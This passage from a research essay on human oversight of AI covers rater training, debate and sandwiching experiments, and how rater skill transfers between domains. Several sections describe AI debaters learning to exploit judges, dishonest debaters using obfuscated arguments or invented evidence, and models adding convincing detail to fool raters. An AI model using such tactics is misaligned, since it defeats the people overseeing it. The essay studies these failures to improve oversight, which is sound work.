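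This objection weakens the case for preserving every disagreement, but it doesn't mean that all disagreement is noise. Rater C's long run of 2s for boundaries was too regular to be random. Having the psychiatrists rate some replies twice would have shown how stable their other scores were. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who consistently interprets a criterion in an unusual way will pass such a test, so Rater A and Rater C could both have passed it while meaning different things by "boundaries".

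If people have no preference yet, training will help create one. That isn't necessarily bad, since jurors also form their views during a trial, and we usually consider those views better than first impressions. But the developer could no longer claim to have measured what people wanted before the training, and a course that presented only one side would largely determine the result.

### One reply under each view

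One message in the clinician study is from someone who has been drinking more often, has longer hangovers and is struggling at work, and whose wife wants them to cut back. Suppose a chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, suggests two days without alcohol this week, and recommends seeing a doctor if that is difficult. It doesn't mention that it is an AI. Judging by their interviews, Rater A would give this reply a high score for boundaries and Rater C a low one.

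| Purpose of the ratings | Training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the company's standard | Learn the company's rule on disclaimers and practise on replies it has scored | Match with the company's scores on new replies |
| Estimate a fact | Predict whether people who got similar replies saw a doctor, then learn what they did | Accuracy of predictions about other people |
| Find out what a community thinks | Learn only what the question means | Match with the answers of a larger sample of the community |
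| Let representatives decide | Learn what is known about the effects of disclaimers and hear the arguments, without a model answer | A representative group whose members understood the choice |
| Check for a settled preference | Practise using a "no preference" option | Same answer when the reply returns weeks later or in other words |

Suppose both psychiatrists give the reply a 2 after a training course. If the company requires disclaimers, the course has succeeded. If the company wants to know whether disclaimers lead more people to see a doctor, it has learned nothing new, because the psychiatrists may now share a mistake. If it had instead recruited a representative group to decide how a chatbot should behave, training everyone to give the same score would have replaced the group's decision with the trainer's.

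Whatever labellers think about the disclaimer, the reply's suggestion of two dry days may be unsafe, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous for someone who is physically dependent on alcohol. A labeller who doesn't know this is making an error that training can correct. But if a course taught labellers to check only for the disclaimer, they could agree perfectly and all still approve of the advice.

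## Judges of AI debates tested where the answer is hidden

A labeller may not know that stopping drinking suddenly can be dangerous. She could learn this from a course on alcohol, or while she is judging, from a second AI system that looks for faults in the first one's reply. In a debate, two AI systems criticise each other's answers, and the labeller decides which of them is right. Debate is mainly a way to give people better help, but research on it has produced some of the most careful tests of how well people judge what they cannot check.

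### Sandwiching

These tests use a design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model knows more than non-experts, but experts can still tell whether it is right. The non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested, without seeing the experts' answers, which the researchers then use to score the result. Success gives researchers some reason to try the method where nobody has the answers.

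Cotra has called for projects in which non-experts evaluate legal advice, medical advice, programming or physics. She says raters can't just mark down whatever they don't understand, because that would make the model much less useful than it could be, and models trained on a crude measure such as profit might overtake it.

A simple way to score a method is to ask how much of the distance between non-experts and experts it covers:

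$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{accuracy without help}}.$$

If non-experts are right 50% of the time alone and 80% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the help has closed 75% of the gap.

### How a debate works

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins. The judge doesn't have to think of passports herself. If both debaters argue well, she can also take the first one's silence as a sign that there is no better objection to Bali.

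In experiments, a debate usually runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each debater an answer to defend.
2. The judge sees the question and both answers, but not the material that would settle it.
3. The debaters write opening arguments without seeing each other's.
4. They reply to each other over several rounds, and can quote short pieces of evidence that the judge knows are genuine.
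5. The judge picks an answer and says how confident she is.

Developers would train the AI debaters to win, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, the best way to win is to tell the truth.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that it amplifies the abilities she already has. If she changes her mind when someone exposes her bias, she will reach better verdicts than she could alone, but if she enjoys hearing her bias confirmed, she will reward debaters for confirming it. There may therefore be a threshold of ability below which debate does harm, and nobody knows whether most people are above it.

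Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as forecasting tournaments found superforecasters. They ask whether practice, formal training in argument or peer review would help, and whether researchers can select good judges without an answer key. They also ask whether people who judge well in one domain judge well in others. If not, Irving and Askell would have little confidence in debate on questions that nobody can check. They see some hope because judging an argument is a different skill from knowing the subject, and may carry over between domains even where knowledge doesn't.

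### Experiments with hidden stories

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that in early experiments, human debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used harder conditions for the judge and longer debates. Participants debated difficult questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debating team and six of the researchers. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. By then, the quotations they had seen made up on average only 3.5% of the story.

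Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Without help, they would have been right about half the time, since they had almost no idea of the answer beforehand. The researchers estimate that about 92.5% was achievable, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. By that estimate, debate closed about 80% of the gap between guessing and the highest achievable accuracy.

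They also measured whether judges knew how sure to be. If a judge gives the correct answer a probability $p$ and asks for $t$ extra rounds, her score is

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t.$$

A judge who answers 50% at the start scores −1. A judge who always says 95% scores −0.07 when she is right and −4.32 when she is wrong. If she is right 74% of the time, she averages −1.18 before the penalty for extra rounds, which is worse than answering 50% at the start. If she always said 74% instead, she would average −0.83. The actual averages were −1.24 for consultancy and −0.89 for debate. Debate judges were better calibrated than consultancy judges, but when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

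Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with AI models. They recruited and trained 30 people, and kept 21 as judges. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. In earlier research, people who read the story got 89% of such questions right, though Khan and colleagues think the true figure for the questions they selected is higher. Debate closed 97% of the gap between people who saw only the question and answers and people who read the story if the readers' true accuracy is 89%, and 70% of it if their accuracy is 100%. Judges were at least 75% confident after reading a finished debate on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

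### Debates about science and technology

Real labellers often have opinions before they start. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore chose ten little-known topics in science and technology and recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

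Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people read debates on the question they answered. The 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 68%, so they may have done no better than chance. The debate group started at 41% and the consultancy group at 51%, so if some people had just guessed again, accuracy would have moved towards 50% and improved only in the debate group. The groups' final scores differ by 9 points, only about 1.2 times the standard error.

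Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them, so the design lacks the expert check used in sandwiching experiments. They mention an earlier study by Rahman and colleagues (2025), which also grouped people by their prior beliefs and found smaller gains among those who started out more accurate.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
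|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | People | AI models | AI models |
| Accuracy without help | About 50% | 60% | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy |
| Accuracy with one expert | 74% | 78% | 49% |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% | 88% | 58% |
| Practice | Correct answer after every debate | Training, then a test without feedback | One debate each |

### Practice and feedback

Michael and colleagues' judges practised with feedback, learning the right answer after each debate and meeting regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. But the researchers wanted to make the judges as good as possible, not to measure how they learned, and their main analysis combines debates from February to August without comparing early and late ones.

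Practice may explain part of the difference between debate and consultancy. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June. They say that by the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were quite experienced with human debates but still gaining experience with consultancy. Judges with more practice at consultancy might have scored higher than 74%. The difference was still barely significant after the researchers adjusted for which judges took part, but this adjustment doesn't account for how much practice each judge had.

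Khan and colleagues gave their judges seven batches of questions over five weeks before the test. They withheld feedback during the four-week test so that the judges would not keep learning. The judges' high accuracy shows that trained people can judge well for a month without being told how they are doing, at least on questions like the ones they trained on. The test had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of that accuracy came from the training.

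Khan and colleagues' method of selecting judges is also relevant to developers who have no answer key. They chose the 21 judges by how far each agreed with others and how well each explained their decisions, and deliberately ignored whether the answers were correct. Poor explanations could reveal some of the mistakes that judges share, which measuring agreement would miss. Comparing the accuracy of the people kept with that of the people removed would show whether such a filter works.

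Some people seem to judge debates better than others. In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right every time. Luck explains part of this, because they were singled out for having the best results. The spread estimated with the study's statistical model is smaller. A judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and one the same distance below average about 80%.

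The judges' mistakes show what training might achieve. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after a single round or just after changing their minds, before anyone could answer their final reasoning. If they had got all of these right, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. But preventing this mistake doesn't require training, because debates could instead require one more round, as Michael and colleagues suggest. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater, which is harder to prevent with a rule.

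### Better judges, better help or easier questions

Both story experiments included AI debaters from the GPT-4 family. Judges were right in 78% of these debates in the first experiment and 88% in the second. The second group's five weeks of training could explain the difference, but there are two other possible explanations.

The first is better help for the judges. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, had it write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Their judges may also have had easier questions. Michael and colleagues left out questions that people could answer from one or two sentences of the story, because a single quotation might settle them, and Khan and colleagues don't list this exclusion among their criteria. Any or all of the three could account for the 10 points.

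Comparisons within an experiment avoid much of this confusion. Khan and colleagues drew judges from the same trained pool and questions from the same set for both debate and consultancy, so better help best explains the advantage of debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports a gain from better help, since the researchers trained the debaters and not the judge.

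To isolate the effect of judge training, researchers would have to randomly assign people to training or no training and then show both groups the same recorded debates. They would also need a second subject to find out whether the skill carries over. The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Stories, no debate | Stories, with debate | Medical papers, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
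| Untrained judges | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Judges trained on stories | 56% | 83% | 71% |

Debate adds 20 points for untrained judges. Training adds 8 points when there is a debate but almost nothing otherwise, so people learned to judge debates and not just to guess what happens in stories. On medical papers, trained judges are only 1 point ahead of untrained ones, so the skill barely carried over. Trained judges fell from 83% to 71%, but untrained judges also found the medical questions harder, so the fall alone would not prove this. A third group that judged as many practice debates without learning the answers would show whether people need the feedback or only the practice.

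None of the three experiments with human judges trained people on one kind of question and tested them on another. Carro and colleagues did have some people read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic, but this tests whether a corrected belief spreads to related facts. For example, a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might convince someone that such aircraft carried passengers, and so help her answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy after the debate was 58.4%, not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues claim that the benefit carries over mainly because this figure is similar to the 57.6% in the other group.

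Practice on stories may not carry over well to other subjects. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges had to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so it helped to know what such writers have in mind and what mistakes they make. Their judges also developed tactics for questioning a single expert, such as asking her to extend a quotation. These would be useful with another long text, but not in a dispute about whether a proof is valid. The habit of waiting for the other side's reply should be useful in any debate.

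### Judges who practised against weak opponents

Even a judge whose skill carries over to new subjects might fail against a stronger debater. Irving and Askell stress that a test of judges is informative only if the debaters are good, especially at lying. Experts who serve as debaters may have spent their careers trying to tell the truth, so an honest debater could win an experiment because her opponent lies badly.

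In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when a person did. One tip from the feedback sessions was to ask an AI debater to summarise the whole story, because one defending the wrong answer might reveal evidence against it. A judge who practised on GPT-4 could learn many such tricks, and each would raise her accuracy, but they might all stop working when developers released a model that was better at lying.

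AI debaters trained to win may learn to cause judging errors that benefit them, as a model trained on labellers' preferences can. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which a weaker AI model was the judge. Training the debaters raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. No comparable experiment has trained AI debaters against people taught to resist them.

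The best reply is that as the dishonest debater gets stronger, the honest one does too. Khan and colleagues tested this with AI judges by making the debaters more persuasive. The judges became less accurate in consultancy as the expert became more persuasive, but more accurate in debate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If the same is true of human judges, a skill learned against weak debaters may become more useful as both sides get stronger.

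But the debaters in Khan and colleagues' study could prove that their quotations were genuine. The researchers acknowledge that without such proof, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. The models had also been trained to be honest, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for models inclined to deceive.

Results from other research with AI models are mixed. In the debate game in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the side responsible for oversight did better as its general ability rose, but the side trying to mislead did not. This is a point in favour of improving judges. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises all four games in that research as showing that oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, although debate did best at a given difference in strength.

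### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Even a strong honest opponent may not be enough. Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate counterintuitive physics questions. According to Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters could make long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, though neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

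Suppose an argument has 40 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to examine only one. If the honest debater has to guess which step to challenge, the chance of exposing the flaw is 1 in 40. The judge will probably see a sound step and a failed objection. If the judge learns to distrust long arguments, she will also reject correct ones, because a good proof may need 40 steps too. Training her to reason better doesn't solve this, since even the honest debater, who is an expert, can't find the mistake.

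Michael and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in their debates. That is reassuring for questions that a few quotations can settle, but less so for mathematics or research plans. They also suggest that a judge who can't follow an argument should give both answers similar probabilities, so that she doesn't confidently reward the wrong one. Calibration training might teach this, but it would have to work where judges feel most certain, which is where the judges in their study were overconfident.

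Another approach is to change the rules so that the judge needs less skill. Barnes and Christiano also found that debaters could win with ambiguous language, by using a word in one sense and later claiming they meant another. They proposed cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. That copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its definition to suit them. According to AISI, human experiments can't fully reproduce this, because researchers can't restore a person's earlier state of mind.

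Prover-estimator debate was proposed in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be true. Theoretical results describe when this avoids the problem. However, AISI's research agenda says nobody has tested it empirically and suggests trying it with human participants.

Several judges could also vote, which would make it harder for a debater to win by exploiting one person's weakness, though a vote can't correct a weakness that all the judges share. Carro and colleagues found that combining judges' answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, raised group accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further.

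Developers could also keep retraining the judges. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for human judges. The judges would make new judgments as the debaters improve, including on questions that exploit known biases. The feedback requires questions that have known answers but are hard enough that the latest debaters could still mislead the judges. Such questions will become scarcer as AI systems surpass the experts who write the answer keys.

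Researchers can already test part of the objection by training people on debates between weak AI models, then showing them and an untrained group debates between much stronger ones. They could raise the debaters' strength in steps using Khan and colleagues' method of choosing the most persuasive of several arguments. If the trained group's advantage shrank with each step, developers would know roughly how soon a course becomes outdated. If the trained group did worse than the untrained one, the course would have taught people to trust signs that a stronger debater can fake.

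## Which conditions let training carry over

Real work can differ from practice in more ways than having stronger debaters. The subject may change, raters may face a new kind of output, and months may pass between the course and the job. The table compares how much conditions differed from training in each of the seven cases.

| Case | What people learned | What stood in for ground truth | From training to test | What researchers measured |
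|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world labellers | A rule for choosing between paths | The choice that follows from the rule and the game's points | A new game with different points, in the same session | Match with the rule |
| Workplace raters | The experts' standard on a few dimensions | Consensus scores | New employees, same dimensions | Consistency, and accuracy against the experts |
| Essay markers and research reviewers | A scoring guide, or how to find errors | Committee marks, or planted errors | New essays or papers of the same kind | Both |
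| Experts and forecasters | How confident to be, and simple rules for forecasting | Facts and later events | New questions, sometimes in another field | Accuracy |
| Contract labellers | A rubric, or the signs of machine writing | Reviewers' opinions, or the hidden source of a text | New items, sometimes from a newer model | Mostly consistency, sometimes accuracy |
| Clinicians | How to use a rubric | Nothing | New replies, same rubric | Consistency |
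| Debate judges | How to judge debates about stories | The answer key for each story | New stories, same kind of question | Accuracy |

In most of these cases, people were tested on new items of the kind they had practised on. They moved to a different domain only in the grid worlds and in some of the calibration and forecasting research. The grid-world labellers knew the points in the new game, and calibration training changed people's confidence more than their answers. Forecasting training comes closest to what developers need, because a short general course made people more accurate on political questions it hadn't covered. But those forecasters learned the outcomes as they went, which labellers usually can't do.

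### What theories of expertise imply for raters

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, set out to debate when to trust experts and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs reliably related to what is true or what will happen. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. An experienced fire commander may know that a building is about to collapse, because there are probably early signs and she has seen many fires. A stock trader can't learn to predict a share price in the same way, because the price already reflects any valid public information. Larrick and Feiler,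 in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Practice on known-answer tasks can provide feedback, but it can't create valid cues in the target domain. If Kahneman and Klein are right, training should carry over only as far as the cues that raters learned remain valid. They describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. By asking the nurses about particular incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Someone who had learned only from adult patients could therefore have done worse with babies than someone with no training. Labellers trained in the wrong domain could likewise do worse than untrained ones.

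Kahneman and Klein also expect most professionals to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. For example, auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals often can't tell where their skill ends, so asking labellers whether they feel able to judge a new kind of output won't reliably identify those who can.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields that deal with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied fields with static problems, such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, his review found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors and mathematicians, but poor performance among psychiatrists,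 personnel selectors and court judges. Experts tend to do well when what they judge stays the same, similar cases recur, they can break the problem into parts and they get feedback.

By these criteria, rating finished computer programs is a good candidate for training, because a program stays the same while the rater examines it and she can test its parts. Rating a chatbot's replies to distressed people is a poor candidate, because a reply's value depends on what the person does next, which the rater rarely learns. Programs also become a less stable target if developers keep retraining the model that writes them.

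Shanteau's lists also help in judging what consensus scores are worth. Personnel selectors and psychiatrists do work similar to that of the workplace raters and clinicians in the table. If experienced people in a field perform poorly, training others to agree with them is worth less than it would be in grain inspection. But the criteria are only a rough guide, because some may be results of expertise. Experts may agree and have good tools only because someone has already worked out how to do the task.

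A third theory classifies the ways in which a new task can differ from the old one. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame a century of unresolved argument about transfer on researchers who compared very different things. Their framework has nine dimensions. Three concern what people carry over: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for, and how much people have to remember for themselves. The other six concern the setting:

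- the field of knowledge
- the physical place
- the time that has passed
- the purpose of the task
- whether people work alone or together
- the form of the task, such as written or spoken

The grid-world experiment changed the field of knowledge slightly and left the other five aspects of the setting mostly unchanged. People used the same kind of screen for the same purpose, shortly after their training. They also had little to remember, because those in the partial-return group could read in the question which score to compare. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, explains that far transfer requires people to extract a principle from one setting and recognise that it applies in another. The second step may have failed when calibration training didn't help with petroleum engineering.

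Labellers' answers may depend on what they think the answers will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people often changed their judgments when they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own view to teach the system a norm they thought it should have. A labeller who knows that a practice quiz won't train a system may therefore answer the same item differently at work.

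Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to look for one average effect of far transfer. That is sensible, but a developer can't use their classification to work out whether a month's delay matters more than a change of subject.

### Six conditions compared with the evidence

These theories and the seven cases suggest several conditions that might allow rater training to carry over.

| Condition | Evidence |
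|---|---|
| The same rule applies in both domains | Supported, but not sufficient |
| The rule is easy enough to use without fatigue | Weakly supported |
| Raters can see the features that matter | Supported |
| There is an agreed standard | Supported for consistency, untested for accuracy |
| Feedback continues after training | Contradicted as a requirement over a few weeks, untested for long projects |
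| The outputs are not optimised to exploit raters | Untested with trained people |

The partial-return rule applied equally well to the delivery van and the spaceship, and it carried over. Forecasters could use general rules, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, on questions about many countries. By contrast, the correction that people learned in calibration training stopped being right when the questions became harder. However, the regret rule didn't carry over, even though it also applied to both the van and the spaceship.

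Ease of use is only one possible reason why one grid-world rule carried over and the other didn't, and nobody has tested the effect of fatigue. Ease also depends on the domain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people would find partial return difficult to understand when judging a language model's outputs, which have no on-screen running score.

A difficult rule may become easy with enough practice. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours to acquire their skill, after which good moves come to mind without calculation. But a child learns to distinguish dogs from cats after seeing far fewer examples. The results of half an hour of practice with regret are therefore weak evidence of what a month would achieve.

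The evidence that raters must be able to see the relevant features is stronger. Frequent chatbot users recognised machine-written articles by their typical words and phrases, but one of them recognised none of the articles that a newer model had disguised. Debate judges did better when an opponent pointed out what a single expert had left unsaid, but even an honest expert can't point out a flaw she can't find. Training can teach raters to notice a feature and give it the right weight, but if the feature isn't visible at all, they need a tool or a critic that reveals it.

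An agreed standard helps people be consistent. Detailed guidelines brought people close to unanimity on which posts were hateful. Three psychiatrists who had trained together without a shared view of disclaimers still disagreed about them. People don't have to agree with a standard to apply it, since grid-world labellers followed a rule that many of them often disagreed with. Forecasting doesn't need an agreed standard.

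Consistency can probably improve accuracy too. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, then applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A formula gives each test score the same weight for every patient, while a clinician's weights vary.

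Training that makes raters more consistent might improve their accuracy in the same way, if they already give each feature roughly the right weight. But a reward model fitted to many labels is also a kind of formula and may already average out much of this random variation, in which case more consistent raters would help developers less than Goldberg's result suggests. And if raters give too much weight to the wrong feature, such as length, greater consistency could make their judgments worse.

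Continued feedback doesn't seem essential in the short term. Trained debate judges did well during a month without it, and the benefit of calibration training may have lasted several months. But trained reviewers' advantage at finding planted errors had mostly faded within about nine months. None of these studies randomly assigned some trained people to keep receiving feedback and others to stop, so they can't show how much continued feedback would have helped.

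People also don't always learn from feedback. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted how candidates would do, but he still felt sure that he understood each candidate. A developer therefore needs to check whether feedback changes a labeller's judgments, not just whether she received it.

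The last condition matters most, because RLHF violates it by design. Most of the evidence that this leads models to exploit mistakes comes from experiments with AI graders and judges. The disguised articles are the closest test with people, and they hardly affected the group's majority vote. But asking a model to sound human is a much weaker challenge than training it on thousands of the readers' own verdicts, so this result is weak evidence of how trained labellers would cope.

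### A test with three domains

A developer can use three domains to test whether training transfers before relying on it. Suppose raters have to judge whether research plans that nobody has carried out yet have flaws that would make their results useless. Domain A, used for practice, could contain short plans with planted flaws. Domain B could contain plans for finished but unpublished studies, some of which turned out to have such flaws. The experimenters know which, but the raters don't. Domain C contains the plans that nobody has carried out yet.

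The test would then work as follows:

1. Randomly assign people to a trained or an untrained group. The trained group judges plans from domain A and learns the correct answer after each one.
2. Give both groups the same rubric and exactly the same question. Otherwise, as in the grid worlds, the wording may explain part of the difference.
3. Wait about as long as raters would have to remember the training in the real project.
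4. Have both groups judge the same plans from domain B, without feedback. Include sound plans, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't get a high score.
5. Compare the groups' accuracy, counting everyone who was assigned to them and not just those who passed a final quiz.
6. Use the trained raters in domain C only if they did better than the untrained group in domain B.

A third group could practise on the plans from domain A without seeing the answers, to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

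The share of flawed plans in domain B should also resemble the share in domain C. AISI points out that people who audit AI systems for rare failures may struggle to pay attention when nearly everything they see is fine. Even if a rater's attention never lapses, her flags are less likely to be correct when flaws are rare. Suppose she flags 90% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. If half the plans are flawed, 90% of the plans she flags are flawed. If only 2% are flawed, this falls to about 16%.

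### How many judgments the test needs

If raters judge $n$ independent items and get a share $p$ of them right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error with 50 items is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. With 400 items, the margin is about 4 points.

Comparing two groups takes more data because both accuracy figures are uncertain. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the developer needs about 290 independent judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If training raises accuracy only from 75% to 80%, the developer needs about 1,100 per group.

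Judgments by the same person aren't independent. If each person judged 50 plans, and their judgments were as correlated as in the calculation for the grid worlds, detecting the 5-point gain would take about 130 people in each group, 13 times as many as in that experiment.

Adding raters also can't make up for having too few items. If 130 people all judge the same 50 plans, they produce 6,500 judgments, but the result may still depend on which plans the developer chose. It would be better to use several hundred plans and have both groups judge the same ones, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with their paths. A difficult plan then lowers both groups' scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them.

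### Checking raters without an answer key

Once raters start work in domain C, the developer can no longer measure their accuracy directly, but can still look for signs of trouble. One method is to show them some items twice. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested an index that combines how well people distinguish between items with how steadily they judge the same one:

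$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

The name comes from Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. With two scores per item, discrimination is twice the variance of the items' average scores. Inconsistency is half the squared difference between an item's two scores, averaged over the items.

Suppose a rater gives three plans 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and later gives them 3, 5 and 7. Her discrimination is 12.5 and her inconsistency is 0.33, so her index is 37.5. Another rater gives the same plans 4, 5 and 6, and later 6, 4 and 5. His index is only 0.5, because his scores for the same plan vary more than his average scores for different plans. His scores probably don't reflect any stable feature of the plans.

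Weiss and colleagues tested the index on tasks with known answers, to see whether it would identify the most accurate people without using those answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 golfers putted towards a target. Rankings by the index and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. This is encouraging, but with so few people both correlations are imprecise, and the one for arithmetic could be close to zero.

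A high index doesn't guarantee that the judgments are right. Someone who scored each plan by its number of pages would give it the same score every time, so her inconsistency would be 0 and her index infinite. Weiss and colleagues call a high index necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They also report earlier research on simulated air traffic control, in which the index kept rising during training long after the number of errors had stopped falling. People may have made real progress that the error count missed, or they may have just become steadier, and a developer couldn't tell which from the index alone.

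Agreement with the group's average answer predicted accuracy well in both of Weiss and colleagues' experiments, but it would be much less useful in domain C if the raters made the same mistakes.

Developers can also check whether a rater's judgments are logically coherent. If she says that a plan has a 60% chance of producing a clear result, she shouldn't give it a 70% chance of producing a clear result that other researchers can repeat. If she prefers plan 1 to plan 2 and plan 2 to plan 3, she should usually prefer plan 1 to plan 3. Contradictions show that something is wrong, but consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. If someone's sums are always 20 too low, her answers fit the pattern of addition perfectly but are all wrong. In the arithmetic experiment, how closely people's answers followed the pattern of the correct rule did not correlate with their accuracy. According to AISI,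 Burns and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in training AI models, where consistency methods often fail to provide a useful signal.

The best evidence comes later, when some of the plans in domain C are carried out and their results show whether the raters missed a flaw. But if researchers carry out only the plans that the raters approved, nobody will learn which good plans the raters rejected. The raters might then see a high success rate and conclude that they judge well, even if the rejected plans would have succeeded just as often.

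Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of such misleading feedback. An early 20th-century doctor often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he had predicted. Developers could avoid learning only from the plans they approved by also carrying out a small random sample of the rejected ones, where this is safe and affordable.

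### Why success in domain B may not extend to domain C

Suppose raters learn in domain A that the more detailed of two plans is usually better. In domain B, a rater who always picks the more detailed plan is right on 80% of pairs. In domain C, a language model trained on such choices adds convincing detail to weak plans, and her accuracy falls to 40% even though she applies the same rule just as carefully. She still gives the same answer when a pair is repeated, and her choices never contradict each other, so only the plans' later results would reveal the problem.

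Measuring how the raters' accuracy varies between domains requires several test domains, preferably ones that differ from the practice items in the ways that domain C does. One could contain harder problems, for example, and another the outputs of a model trained to win the raters' approval. Testing 400 items from domain B instead of 50 would only make the estimate of the raters' accuracy in that domain more precise.

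Even then, the prediction may be very uncertain. Suppose a developer tests the course in five domains, and accuracy rises by an average of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 6 points between domains. If the gains follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the gain in another domain of the same kind runs from −10 to 26 points, so the developer couldn't rule out that the course would make raters less accurate there.

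Domain C may also differ systematically from every domain the developer can test. Testing requires an answer key, which people can write only where someone can find the answers. In those domains, the cues are probably easier to see and experts are probably more likely to agree. The evidence suggests that training works better under those conditions. If so, the average result across the test domains will tend to overstate how much training helps in domain C.
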